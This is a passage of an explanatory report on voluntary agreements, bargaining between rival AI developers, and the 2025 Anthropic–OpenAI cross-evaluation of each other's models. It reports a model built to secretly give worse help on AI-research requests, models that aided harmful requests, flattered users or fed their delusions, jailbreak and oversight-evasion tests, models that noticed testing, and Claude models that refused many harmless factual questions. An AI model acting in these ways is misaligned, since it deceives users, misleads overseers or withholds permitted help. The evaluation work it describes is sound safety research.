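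If an incident cost $60 million instead, the developer would install the monitor without any threat of a law, because volunteering would cost $5.9 million and doing nothing $6 million. Liability and reputation can thus partly replace a regulatory threat. Segerson concluded that the market may provide this incentive well for some goods and badly for others, depending mainly on whether consumers and producers perceive the risks correctly. She also pointed out that bad food harms the customer, who can stop buying it, whereas pollution harms third parties. AI looks more like pollution in this respect, because a model that helps someone attack a hospital's network harms people who never bought it.

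The idea that a possible legal outcome shapes a private bargain predates these models. Robert Mnookin and Lewis Kornhauser set it out in *Bargaining in the Shadow of the Law* (1979), an article about divorce. Most divorcing couples settle without a judge deciding the terms, but each spouse knows roughly what a court would order. The law therefore gives each of them what Mnookin and Kornhauser called bargaining endowments. For example, a parent who would probably win custody in court can ask for more in a private settlement.

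The article also covers factors that the simple pollution model omits, such as the cost of continuing the dispute and each side's attitude to risk. Segerson assumed that companies are neutral about risk or can insure against it. If they aren't, a vague law helps the side that minds uncertainty less. For example, a developer that dreads an unpredictable law might pay 60 to avoid an expected cost of 50. In the worked example, it would then accept an effort of up to 8.7 instead of 7.9.

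Disagreement about the chance of a mandate can rule out a settlement altogether. Suppose the developer puts that chance at 20% and the regulator puts it at 90%. The developer will accept no more than 5.0 and the regulator no less than 5.9, so there is no settlement range. There would be one if both sides believed the same figure, whether 20% or 90%. The guarantee of a mutually beneficial agreement therefore depends on shared expectations as well as on there being only one company.

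### When nobody can enforce the agreement

Most real agreements with polluters give the regulator no legal way to enforce the company's promise. *Voluntary agreements under endogenous legislative threats and imperfect enforcement* (Glachant, 2004) models this situation. If the polluter breaks the agreement, the regulator can only ask Congress for the law it had held back. That takes time, and the polluter can lobby Congress to weaken the law.

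His model can be illustrated with the same public benefit of 20a. The cost is a² whether the effort is voluntary or required by law, because he assumes that the voluntary route is no cheaper. The best law would then require an effort of 10. Suppose the key legislator puts a weight of 0.6 on public welfare and 0.4 on campaign contributions. To get a weaker law, the developer has to contribute enough to make up for the welfare the legislator gives up. Its cheapest option is a law that requires an effort of 6, which costs 36 in compliance and 24 in contributions, for a total of 60.

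If a court could enforce the agreement, the developer would accept an effort of up to 7.7, because 7.7² is about 60. The regulator would accept anything above 6. An enforceable agreement would always be better than the law, because the developer would put some of the money it saved on lobbying into safety.

Without enforcement, the developer compares the cost of keeping its promise today with the cost of a law later. If it counts later costs at 80%, the threatened law counts as a cost of 48, and the developer will keep a promise of up to 6.9, which is still better than the law. If it counts later costs at only 50%, the threatened law counts as 30, and the developer will keep a promise of no more than 5.5, so the regulator would do better to ask Congress for the law immediately.

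The developer will sign in both cases. Glachant showed that a polluter in this position is willing to sign any agreement, however strict, because signing postpones the law even if the polluter then cheats. At 80%, signing and then cheating cuts the developer's cost from 60 to 48. The regulator therefore cannot tell from the signature whether the developer means to comply.

The regulator usually can't see how impatient the developer is. It can set a low target that even an impatient developer will meet, or a higher one that only a patient developer will meet. If it asks for 6.9 and the developer counts later costs at 65% of their full value, the developer will break the agreement, because the highest target it would meet is 6.2.

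In the published version of *Non-Binding Voluntary Agreements*, Glachant (2007) concluded that unenforceable agreements can be better for society than legislation when lobbying is very effective and neither side discounts the future heavily. The example supports the point about lobbying. If the legislator's weight on public welfare drops from 0.6 to 0.4, the law requires only 4. Even the impatient developer will keep a promise of up to 4.5, so the agreement can now achieve more safety than the law. This is only because the law has become so weak, and the public gets less safety than before.

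The White House accord is the clearest AI case of an agreement without new legal penalties. By Glachant's reasoning, six signatures on it are weak evidence of what the companies will do, because a company that expects the next year to decide its market position will heavily discount a law that might come in three years. His model leaves out reputation, though. A developer caught breaking a public promise would lose some trust among customers and legislators well before any new law took effect.

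### Acting first to forestall a law

In the model in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000), companies cut pollution without waiting for a regulator to invite them to talks. Consumers then decide whether it's still worth campaigning for a law, which takes money and effort because they have to learn about the issue, find one another and lobby. Companies can therefore prevent a campaign by cutting pollution just enough to make it not worthwhile.

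Suppose a successful campaign would produce a law requiring an effort of 7. The law would cost the developer 49, plus 10 for lobbying against it, or 59 in total. Each unit of effort is worth 20 to the campaigners. If the developer acts first, total effort after a later successful campaign would be 7 plus 0.3 for each unit of voluntary effort. This reflects a result in the working version, Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (1998), where voluntary effort reduces what the law adds, but by less than one for one.

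If a campaign costs 70, the developer can prevent it with an effort of 5. The campaigners could raise the total to 8.5, but the extra 3.5 units are worth exactly 70 to them, so they would gain nothing by campaigning. The developer spends 25 instead of 59. The campaigners are also better off, because they get a benefit of 100 without having to campaign, whereas a campaign against a developer that had made no effort would leave them with 140 − 70 = 70.

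A campaign that costs 140 or more isn't worth starting, so the developer does nothing. If a campaign costs only 14, the developer would need an effort of 9 to prevent it. That would cost 81, and the developer would rather risk a law. The developer therefore forestalls campaigns only when their cost is intermediate. Maxwell and colleagues concluded from this that if a government pays for consumers to take part in politics, companies may give up on voluntary action, and both sides may end up worse off.

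They found that forestalling regulation leaves everyone better off under certain conditions, once the savings on lobbying are counted. But their model assumes that consumers are identical and all share the cost of a campaign. In the example, the safety effort is 5 where the law would have required 7, so someone who is exposed to the risk but would never have paid for the campaign gets less protection and no savings in return. Many of the people whom a dangerous AI model could harm are in this position.

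Voluntary pollution cuts are also binding in this model. A company might build them into its production process or sell an environmental group the right to decide how that process works. Joint safety reviews don't fit this assumption well, because a developer can stop taking part after one AI system. Buying hardware-based security or publishing an AI system's weights in a restricted form would be harder to reverse, and so more convincing to people deciding whether to campaign for regulation.

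Maxwell and colleagues found that competing companies can forestall a law over a wider range of campaign costs if they coordinate, and they took this as support for letting companies in an industry plan voluntary cuts together.

### Escalating sanctions

In the models so far, the threat is a single law that either passes or doesn't. In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed a series of escalating responses, which they drew as a pyramid. A regulator starts at the base with persuasion. If a company doesn't cooperate, the regulator moves up to warnings, then civil penalties, criminal penalties, and finally the suspension or loss of a licence. It moves back down when the company starts to comply. Most cases should be settled at the base, because companies know the regulator can escalate.

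A regulator that can only shut a company down will rarely do so over a moderate fault, and the company knows this. Suppose an AI developer sees a 10% chance of a drastic order that would cost it 100. Its expected cost is 10, so if voluntary effort a costs 0.8a², it would accept an effort of up to about 3.5 to avoid the order. A smaller order that would cost 30 but has a 90% chance of being imposed has an expected cost of 27, and the developer would accept an effort of up to about 5.8 to avoid it. A milder sanction can therefore lead to more voluntary effort if the regulator is much more likely to use it.

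The steps between a friendly talk and a ban therefore matter a great deal. The EU's AI Act already has several, and Fathom was in effect asking for more of them in the FRONTIER Act.

Responsive regulation needs a regulator that can tell cooperation from pretence and that deals with the same company repeatedly. AI developers release new models often, which gives the regulator repeated chances to respond. But escalating from persuasion to penalties is a poor defence against a single catastrophic failure, because the harm has already happened by the time the regulator learns that persuasion has failed. Ayres and Braithwaite also worried that a regulator and a company that cooperate for years can grow too close. They wanted public interest groups to have the same information as the regulator and to take part in negotiations, but joint reviews between developers normally offer neither.

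### How far the models apply to AI

The biggest difference is who negotiates. In Segerson and Miceli's model, the regulator can drop the threat in exchange for a promise. A rival developer can't promise that Congress or the European Commission won't regulate, so a successful joint review only makes a law less likely. Suppose it cuts the chance of the mandate from 50% to 30%. If the voluntary work wouldn't reduce the cost of complying with a later law, this cut is worth 20 to the reviewed developer. The developer would then accept an effort of at most 5.0, compared with 7.9 if the agreement removed the threat altogether. In this respect, a joint review resembles Maxwell and colleagues' forestalling more than a negotiated agreement. A rival's goals may also differ greatly from a regulator's, which calls for a model of unequal stakes.

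Effort is also harder to measure. A regulator can measure a factory's emissions in tonnes, but safety has no such unit. In the invented dispute, the model switched off its log in 12 of 200 runs, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3.5% to 10%. If the developers had agreed on a limit of 5%, the test couldn't show whether the model exceeded it.

Punishment deters developers less when broken promises often go unnoticed. In the Glachant example, the patient developer would keep a promise of up to 6.9. If the regulator noticed only half of all breaches, that would drop to 4.9, below the 6 that the law required. This comparison is a little unfair to voluntary agreements, because a law is also hard to enforce when nobody can measure compliance. The result is a stronger argument for auditors with access to a developer's records than for legislation as such.

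The models also assume that partial effort has some value. This is usually true of pollution, since halving emissions reduces the damage. Some AI safeguards may be closer to all or nothing. If a half-finished defence against model theft stops no capable thief, the money spent on it is wasted. Suppose the public benefit in the worked example is 200 at an effort of 10 and zero below that. Only an agreement on 10 is then worth having. It would cost the developer 80, and the developer would accept it only if the chance of a law were at least 80%. Below that chance there is no settlement range, and the result that some agreement always exists fails. Nobody knows which AI risks call for all-or-nothing safeguards, and developers and regulators who disagree about the harm may not even agree on what a mandate should require.

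A regulator that knows less than the developer will also bargain badly. At a 50% threat, a developer whose voluntary costs are 0.8a² could claim that they are 1.2a². A regulator that believed this would think the developer could accept no more than 6.5, and might never ask for the 7.9 it could actually accept. Joint review has an advantage here because a rival that has retrained its own models knows roughly how long the work takes and can challenge an inflated estimate. The regulator benefits only if it hears about the challenge and the rival has no reason to understate the costs.

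Finally, p, the probability of legislation, can change. *Innovation Under the Threat of Stricter Environmental Standards* argues that a government's best policy for encouraging cleaner technology can be to regulate with a probability below one, and that such a threat can be credible. In *Voluntary Agreements under Endogenous Legislative Threats*, the probability depends on lobbying by polluters and environmental groups, and agreements that improve on the law still emerge. The probability of a federal law requiring AI audits seems to depend on similar lobbying, as well as on elections, court cases and the next serious incident.

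Segerson (2018) noted in a later survey, *Voluntary Pollution Control under Threat of Regulation*, that some scholars think voluntary approaches work best when backed by a strong regulatory threat. The threat also has to last. Suppose a developer agrees to an effort of 5.4 when the chance of a mandate is 50%, and an election then cuts that chance to 20%. Keeping the promise costs 23, while the expected cost of the mandate is now only 20. If nothing else holds the developer to its promise, it will ask to renegotiate or quietly do less. Commitments that the European Commission has made binding would hold up better, because the developer would still face a penalty for breaking them.

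## Models of unequal stakes and bargaining power

In the pollution models, a company negotiates with a regulator that wants a public benefit, whereas the parties to a joint safety review sell competing products and may each gain from the other's trouble. Economists have studied this kind of bargain less. Brau and Carraro (2011) noted in *The Design of Voluntary Agreements in Oligopolistic Markets* that most research on voluntary agreements studies either a single industry representative dealing with a public body or companies' behaviour towards each other. General bargaining theory can fill part of this gap, but like the pollution models, it shows only the direction of an effect, not its size.

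### Where the inequality comes from

A market lead affects bargaining in two ways. A developer well ahead of its rivals can wait a few weeks for a repair, while one in a close race may lose customers for good by waiting. But the leader also has more sales to lose if an audit delays its product.

A developer also can't easily leave the talks if it depends on the other party for computing power or money, as OpenAI did on Microsoft. A reviewing developer might be sued for publishing a false finding or withholding a true one. A developer with revenue below $500 million is exempt from the Illinois audit duty, so a rival can't use that duty as a threat against it. Small firms may also have no say in the rules, for example if they are left out of the standards body that larger developers are planning.

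Finally, the reviewed developer knows far more about its own model than the reviewer does. In June 2026 this caused a row over Anthropic's Fable 5. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) recounts that the model was meant to detect requests aimed at developing frontier language models and give less effective help without telling the user. Anthropic had disclosed this policy in the model's documentation. After an outcry, it apologised and said it would make the safeguard visible. Under the original policy, a rival testing the model's research skills couldn't have known whether a poor answer was due to the model's limits or the safeguard.

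Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic would continue to downgrade some requests, partly because its terms of service prohibit customers from using the model to build competing AI systems. Anthropic called this restriction standard across the industry. A rival that wants to test the model on this kind of work may therefore need special permission, which would give the reviewed developer some control over the tests.

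### An illustration with two developers

Suppose one developer has found a fault in another's model, and the two are negotiating a remedy. The figures below are illustrative and in millions of dollars. Any remedy costs the reviewed developer exactly what it is worth to the reviewing developer. If they fail to agree, the reviewing developer escalates to an authority at a cost of 5, and the authority has a 50% chance of ordering an audit. The audit would cost the reviewed developer 40 and be worth 30 to the reviewing developer.

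Without an agreement, the reviewed developer expects to lose half of 40, so it will accept a remedy costing up to 20. The reviewing developer expects to gain half of 30, minus the 5 it spends on escalating, so it wants a remedy worth at least 10. Both will therefore accept a remedy between 10 and 20, and with equal bargaining power they agree on 15.

| Case | Least the reviewing developer accepts | Most the reviewed developer accepts | Result with equal power |
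|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 10 | 20 | 15 |
| Escalating costs the reviewing developer 15 | 0 | 20 | 10 |
| The audit would cost the reviewed developer 80 | 10 | 40 | 25 |
| The audit is worth 60 to the reviewing developer | 25 | 20 | No settlement |

In the second case, the reviewing developer could be harmed by escalating. For example, its own model might have the same fault, and the authority might look at that too. Its fallback drops to zero, which leaves it indifferent between escalating and dropping the matter, and the remedy shrinks from 15 to 10 although the fault is just as serious. If it stood to lose more than 15 by escalating, its threat to do so would not be credible, and a reviewed developer that knew this could refuse to do anything.

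In the last case, the rival stands to gain so much from an audit that it demands at least 25, more than the reviewed developer will pay. In general, a settlement exists only if

chance of an audit × (its worth to the reviewing developer − its cost to the reviewed developer) ≤ cost of escalating

When an audit would cost the reviewed developer more than the rival would gain, the two can always find terms they both prefer to the risk of an audit. When the rival would gain more, a stronger background threat of audit makes settlement harder. For example, if an audit is worth 60 to the rival and costs the reviewed developer 40, they can settle only if the chance of an audit is 25% or less. In the pollution models, by contrast, a stronger threat generally led to a more demanding agreement.

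If an audit delays a product and costs its developer 40 in sales, several competitors will usually share those sales, so a single rival would gain less than 40. A rival could gain more if the delay let it win something lasting, such as a large government contract or a lead in automated research. The no-settlement case is therefore most plausible in a close race for a large prize.

### Patience and private knowledge

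15 is the "equal power" result in the sense that the Nash bargaining solution assumes symmetry. As Carraro, Marchiori and Sgobbi (2005) explain in *Advances in Negotiation Theory*, this assumption treats the parties as interchangeable except for their fallbacks and the agreements open to them. The solution leaves out the bargaining process, where one party may be more desperate than the other.

Ariel Rubinstein's 1982 model, which Carraro and colleagues also explain, has the parties take turns making offers. Each wants a deal sooner rather than later. A party accepts an offer if it is at least as good as waiting a round and making its own. If both know how patient the other is, the first offer is accepted immediately, and the party that makes it gets this share of the gain:

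(1 − *d*₂) / (1 − *d*₁*d*₂)

Here *d*₁ is the fraction of value that the first party keeps if it waits one round, and *d*₂ is the corresponding fraction for the second party.

In the starting case, the gain to divide is 10, the width of the settlement range. Suppose the reviewed developer makes the first offer and each round of talks takes a week. If both developers keep 95% of the value after a week's wait, the reviewed developer gets about 51% of the gain and the remedy is 14.9. If the reviewed developer is about to launch and keeps only 80%, its share drops to about 21% and the remedy rises to 17.9. A developer with a comfortable lead would feel less of this pressure. A deadline can shift the pressure to the reviewing developer, for example if the review ends after ten days and the reviewed developer may then launch anyway.

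Talks can also fail when both sides would prefer some remedy to escalation, because one side doesn't know the other's fallback. Suppose the reviewing developer can make a single take-it-or-leave-it demand and doesn't know whether the reviewed developer would lose 40 or only 24 from an audit. The reviewed developer would accept a demand of up to 20 in the first case and up to 12 in the second, so it would always accept 12. If the reviewing developer demands 20, it gets 20 when the loss is 40 and otherwise has to escalate, which is worth 10 to it. Demanding 20 is better on average if it thinks the larger loss is more than 20% likely. At 30%, it would demand 20 and fail to reach an agreement 70% of the time.

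Remedies raise a similar problem. *The Cherry-Picking Trap* (2026) studies bargaining in which some proposals may be unworkable and the responding party may be unable to evaluate them. A reviewed developer could offer a monitor that it says is worth 14 to the rival. If the rival thinks the monitor has a 60% chance of working and is otherwise useless, it values the offer at only 8.4 and escalates. An honest developer with a good remedy can lose a settlement this way. Letting the rival test the repaired model would help, if the developer is willing to give access again.

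### Mutual leniency

A reviewing developer may keep quiet about a fault because it expects the same favour later. Suppose two developers review each other's models every year, and each year both models have a fault that would cost the developer 15 to repair. Each repair is worth only 6 to the rival, because most of the benefit goes to the public. If both insist on repairs, each gains 6 and pays 15, so each is 9 worse off than if both had kept quiet.

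A developer that breaks this truce gains 6 in the first year but loses 9 every year after that if the other retaliates. The truce therefore holds if both value next year's money at 40% or more of this year's. If the repair were worth 12 to the rival, breaking the truce would gain 12 in the first year and lose only 3 a year after that, so both would have to value next year's money at 80% or more of this year's. Rivals are therefore most likely to be lenient when they gain little from one another's trouble.

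Unequal safety records can break the truce. If one developer's model has a fault only one year in four, that developer expects to pay 3.75 a year for its own repairs and gain 6 from its rival's, so it is better off when both insist. The public would therefore learn more from a review between a careful developer and a careless one than between two careless ones, although the careless developer has little reason to take part.

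*Collective Environmental Agreements* (Millock and Salanié, 2000) analyses free-riding and collusion among polluters that negotiate with a regulator as a group. It finds that each firm's incentive to shirk limits how much pollution such an agreement can cut. The developers in the example collude in a different way, by not reporting what they find, but their agreement is similarly limited to what its members have reason to carry out.

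A mandatory audit can raise the cost of keeping quiet. Suppose there were a 30% chance that an auditor later found the concealed result, and the developer that had left the fault unrepaired would then lose 40. Keeping quiet would cost each developer an expected 12 a year, compared with 9 for insisting on repairs. Such an audit would improve joint reviews without replacing them, as long as the auditor could see what the rivals had written down.

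### Strategic accusation

The opposite failure occurs when a developer exaggerates a fault, or refuses a reasonable remedy, because it wants its rival to face an audit. Suppose the evidence for a fault is weak and escalating would lead to an audit only 20% of the time. After subtracting the 5 for escalating, a developer that values its rival's audit at 60 expects to gain 7, and one that values it at 30 expects to gain 1, even if neither believes that the model is dangerous.

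Official action can be disruptive. Fortune (2026) reported in July 2026 that the Trump administration had lifted restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. It had imposed them on national security grounds, fearing that hostile actors could "jailbreak" the models, or get around their safeguards. Before lifting the restrictions, the government had let Anthropic release Mythos to more than 100 selected American companies and federal agencies. The stated reason for the restrictions was not a rival's complaint, but rivals have the skill to find jailbreaks, and a company that had seen this happen to a competitor would know how much it could gain from a well-timed report.

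A penalty for accusers would discourage weak accusations. If the cost of escalating were 15 instead of 5, neither rival would still gain from the accusation in this example. But the penalty would also discourage sound accusations. In the starting case, raising the cost from 5 to 15 cut the agreed remedy from 15 to 10. It would be better to penalise only accusers whose evidence an audit shows to be false or misleading. An accuser that had honestly reported a result of 12 in 200 runs would then have little to fear, even if the auditor judged the risk acceptable.

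A rival that accuses a developer for profit may still be right, and the profit motive gives it good reason to look hard for faults. When the rival in the last row of the table refuses to settle, the result may be an audit that two friendlier developers would have avoided. Whether the audit is good for safety depends on what it finds. The authority should check the evidence and give little weight to the accuser's confidence.

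### When every developer must agree

Groups of developers may also negotiate common rules, such as a minimum standard for reviews or repairs. *A bargaining model of voluntary environmental agreements* (Manzini and Mariotti, 2003) models negotiations between a regulator and several firms in the same market. Its main result is a "toughest firm principle", meaning that the firm most resistant to environmental control essentially determines the outcome.

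Under a unanimity rule, the developer with the least to lose from a law limits how costly a voluntary standard can be. Suppose three developers each see a 50% chance of a law if they don't agree on a standard. The law would cost them 100, 60 and 30, so they would accept a standard costing up to 50, 30 and 15 respectively. If the standard costs each of them the same, it can't cost more than 15. Doubling the law's cost to the first developer wouldn't raise this limit, because the third would still reject a higher cost. With a majority vote, a standard costing 30 could pass.

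If the law exempted the third developer because of its size, that developer would have no reason to accept any costly standard, and a unanimous agreement would be impossible. The other two could go ahead without it, but they might worry about losing business to a competitor that had not agreed to the standard. Carraro and colleagues point out that partial agreements like this usually emerge when outsiders can benefit from a deal without joining it.

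*How to Agree Without Agreeing* (2026) reaches a similar result for parties that must all accept a restraint. Each party compares its loss from the restraint with its total loss from refusing, which is a direct loss plus the discounted value of the future cooperation it would lose. Suppose a developer's direct loss from refusing is 4, and it discounts future cooperation worth 10 to 80% of that value, or 8. Its limit is then 12, and it accepts a restraint if the loss is less than that. The group can adopt only restraints that fall below the lowest limit of any party, so efforts to strengthen the agreement should focus on that party.

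*On Coordination of Abatement in Voluntary Agreements* (Nentjes and de Vries, 2011) models an agreement that allows unequal contributions. Firms offer one another pollution cuts to prevent regulation, and each firm's offer depends on how much total reduction it gets from the group for each unit of its own. In the model, the firm that saves the most by avoiding regulation contributes the most, out of self-interest.

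If each developer's cost is the square of its effort, their equations imply that a developer facing four times the regulatory cost makes twice the effort. For example, it might contribute 2 units while the other contributes 1, at a total cost of 4 + 1 = 5. Splitting the 3 units equally would lower the total to 4.5, but the second developer's cost would rise from 1 to 2.25, so it has no reason to agree. The bargain is efficient in the sense that neither developer can gain without hurting the other, but it doesn't minimize total cost.

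For AI, this suggests that developers with the most to lose from regulation could fund shared tests or submit to longer reviews, while smaller ones did less. A single standard for everyone may end up only as strict as the most reluctant developer will accept. Unequal contributions are also risky, because a dangerous model from a developer that did less can still cause a disaster.

### A race in which developers can commit to safety

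These bargaining models take the parties' stakes as given. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) instead starts from a race for market supremacy. Two developers compete over many rounds, and each is either safe or unsafe throughout. Safety costs 1 per round and slows a developer down. In the main example, an unsafe developer moves 1.5 times as fast as a safe one. The two share a market benefit of 4 per round in proportion to their speed. The first to complete about 100 steps of development wins a prize of 10,000, which they split if they finish together. An unsafe developer may suffer a disaster that wipes out everything it has gained.

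If the chance of disaster is 60%, two safe developers earn about 51 each per round, counting their share of the prize. An unsafe developer racing a safe one expects about 61, and the safe one gets 0.6. Two unsafe developers expect about 31 each. Each developer therefore does better by being unsafe, whatever the other does, yet both would do better if both were safe than if both were unsafe.

The result depends on the risk of disaster and on *s*, the speed of an unsafe developer relative to a safe one. It changes at risks of 1 − 1/*s* and 1 − 1/(3*s*), which are 33% and 78% when *s* is 1.5.

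| Chance of disaster | Better for the two developers together | What developers tend towards without intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| 33% to 78% | Safe | Unsafe |
| Above 78% | Safe | Safe |

Han and colleagues then simulated a population of 100 developers that tend to copy whichever strategies earn more. Before a race, two developers can agree to act safely. The agreement applies only if both join. If one breaks it, the other developer or an outside institution can slow it down as punishment. A developer that never joined can act unsafely without being punished.

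Punishing every unsafe developer, whether or not it had made a promise, worked less well. When punishment was effective and put little burden on the punisher, it suppressed risk-taking even in the low-risk zone, where risk-taking is beneficial in the model. When punishment was less efficient, much unsafe behaviour remained in the middle zone. Voluntary commitments improved both results. In the low-risk zone, most developers stayed out of agreements and took risks openly. In the lower part of the middle zone, the most successful strategy was to join an agreement, keep it, and punish partners that broke it. Developers using this strategy act safely only with a partner that also commits, so a developer that stays out can't take advantage of their caution. At higher risks, most developers acted safely without an agreement.

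These commitments are much stronger than a joint review because they are binding, and the partner always notices a breach and can punish it. When punishment was less efficient in the simulation, some developers made promises and broke them. A reviewing developer can't directly slow its rival, and a short test may miss the breach. Publishing a damaging result or escalating the dispute might punish the rival, but only if customers or authorities respond.

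The model also leaves out harm to everyone except the developers. This matters most in the low-risk zone. If an unsafe developer moved three times as fast as a safe one, the lower boundary would rise to 67%, so under the model, developing unsafely would be better even with a 60% chance of disaster. That might be reasonable if a disaster only bankrupted the developer, but not if it killed people. Counting harm to the public would shrink this zone and weaken the case for letting developers opt out.

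All the developers in the model are also equally capable and have the same stakes, so it doesn't cover how a market leader would act against a struggling rival. It does show why a developer might promise to be safe only if its competitors do the same. Anthropic adopted a form of that position in 2026.

### Anthropic's changed pause pledge

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Anthropic replaced it with *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* in February 2026. Semafor reported that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause development if its models' capabilities far outpaced safety research. One executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

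Anthropic also argued that a pause by one developer could make the world less safe. If others continued without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", according to a statement quoted in Shapero's *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge* (2026). Tech Newsday's *Anthropic drops binding AI safety pledge in revised policy* reports that the company would still consider slowing down if it had a "significant lead", or strong evidence that all developers of highly capable models were taking robust safety measures. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), from July, retains the policy's appendix on commitments related to competitors.

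In the two-party example, a rival's conduct can affect how much time is spent on repairs. Suppose the remedy is a delay that costs the reviewed developer 5 per week, and an audit would cost it 40 in legal fees and fines. The agreed remedy of 15 then allows three weeks of repairs. If the rival is about to launch a competing model, each week of delay might cost the reviewed developer 10 and be worth 10 to the rival. The developers would still settle on 15, but this would allow only a week and a half of repairs. A reviewing developer that wanted the repair could offer to hold back its own launch, though competition law may restrict such a deal.

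In a post explaining the new policy, Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change. The first was that its capability thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests weren't enough to show that the risk was high. A longer laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act, but its own uncertainty made it hard to argue that they should.

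The second reason was an "anti-regulatory political climate". In bargaining terms, Anthropic judged the background threat of regulation to be weak, so its rivals had little to fear from carrying on as before. The third was that one company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements alone. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that the security needed against the most capable state attackers was "currently not possible" and would probably require government help.

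Competition explains only part of this. A company under commercial pressure has an interest in blaming its rivals, and the other reasons might have been enough to change the policy on their own. Competitors have also influenced one another for the better. Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its first policy in 2023. Anthropic also put demanding safeguards in place in May 2025 without waiting for others, and it considered the burden reasonable. Its willingness to act alone seems to have depended on the size of that burden, as the models would predict.

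The new policy adds outside review of Anthropic's risk reports in certain circumstances, which did not yet apply to the company's models in February. Anthropic chooses the reviewers. They must have no major conflicts of interest, and they receive the report with few or no redactions, so Anthropic is very unlikely to choose a direct competitor.

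## What happened when OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models

In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI, which are direct competitors, ran their own safety tests on each other's models. Both published their findings on 27 August. This is the best-documented joint safety review so far, but nearly all the evidence comes from the two companies, which also chose the tests and graded the answers.

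### How the exercise worked

*Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's half of the exercise. In June and early July, Anthropic tested two of OpenAI's general-purpose models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and two of its reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Anthropic ran the same tests on its own Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. OpenAI (2025) tested those two Claude models and compared them with the same four OpenAI models.

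All six models were already on sale. Anthropic didn't test GPT-5, which OpenAI hadn't yet released. Fortune (2026) later wrote that the two companies had evaluated each other's models before release, but both companies' reports contradict this.

Each company tested the other's models through the public API. Each also relaxed some of the safety filters that sit outside its own models, because the filters would have blocked many of the test questions. The results therefore describe the models themselves. Products such as ChatGPT and the Claude app can include filters and extra instructions, which might have stopped some of the harmful answers.

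OpenAI could read the reasoning that Claude Opus 4 wrote before answering, and it published excerpts. Anthropic didn't have equivalent access to the private reasoning of OpenAI's models, so it had to leave out any test that relied on that reasoning. It also left out o3-pro, OpenAI's flagship reasoning model, because Anthropic's testing software didn't work with the API that o3-pro required.

The companies exchanged results before publication to reduce the chance of major misunderstandings. Neither described a right to veto the other's report or a procedure for settling disagreements. Bowman and colleagues thanked one person from outside the two companies, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, for helping to arrange the exercise. Apollo tests AI models for deceptive behaviour.

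### What Anthropic found

Anthropic automated most of its testing. One copy of Claude Opus 4 played users and invented situations for the model under test. Another copy scored the conversations, usually without being told which model it was judging, and researchers read some of the transcripts. The scores came from about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns and another 250 of 80 turns. Bowman and colleagues regarded the absolute scores as meaningless because they depended heavily on the 250 scenarios Anthropic started from. They relied instead on clear differences between models.

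The most serious difference was in cooperation with misuse. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 often helped with plainly harmful requests, such as those for advice on violent attacks or illegal drugs, when the system prompt encouraged them to comply. A system prompt is the set of standing instructions a business gives a model before its customers use it. In most cases the simulated user only had to ask. Claude Opus 4 did many of the same things but resisted more, and Sonnet 4 and o3 were more cautious still. In a second automated test, with 50 runs per model, the OpenAI models were again somewhat more willing to help. But o3 did no better than the Claude models in that test, so its good result in the earlier one depended partly on the method.

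Anthropic also tested for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and agree with them too readily. Every model except o3 struggled with it to some degree. A more worrying form, in which a model encouraged a user's apparent delusions, appeared in all six models, most often in Claude Opus 4 and GPT-4.1. The model typically disagreed at first and suggested getting help, then began encouraging the delusions after a few turns, so a reviewer who asked only single questions would probably have missed the problem.

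Caution can make models less useful, so Anthropic also measured how often they refused harmless requests in the same extreme scenarios. The rate was about 4% for o3 and below 1% for Sonnet 4.

### What OpenAI found

OpenAI began with the instruction hierarchy, the order of priority in which a model should follow its built-in rules, a business's instructions and a user's requests. In one test, the model had to keep a password secret while a user tried to trick it. Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and o3 all scored perfectly. On a harder version, the Claude models did as well as OpenAI's reasoning models or slightly better. The Claude models also did better than all four OpenAI models when a user pressed them to break the system prompt's rules, although the lead over o3 was small.

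OpenAI tested resistance to jailbreaks by disguising each of 60 forbidden questions in about 20 ways. The Claude models scored slightly below o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI's staff then read a large selection of the apparent failures and concluded that most of the gap came from mistakes by the automated grader. In one example, a landlord asked how to hide his discrimination against families and disabled people. Opus 4 answered with advice on screening tenants lawfully, and the grader marked this as a failure because the model hadn't refused outright. Other failures were genuine, and the Claude models were most vulnerable when a user rephrased a harmful request as a question about the past.

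The largest numerical difference was in how the models handled uncertainty. On factual questions, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the time. In one set of short questions, both Claude models refused about a third of the history questions, and Sonnet 4 refused 81% of the music questions. In a test about real people, o3 gave more than twice as many fully correct answers as the Claude models but also made more false claims (hallucinations). The test was harsh because a single wrong detail made the whole answer count as a hallucination. OpenAI had also switched off web search, and all the models do extremely well on such questions when they can use it.

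Both companies tested for deception and the ability to evade oversight. OpenAI ran 13 scenarios 100 times each and found almost no difference between the two companies' models. Sonnet 4 and o3 deceived least often. Anthropic wasn't acutely concerned about serious sabotage by any of the six models. But OpenAI saw some reasoning models conclude that they were being tested, and a model that realises this may behave better.

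### The trouble with unfamiliar tools

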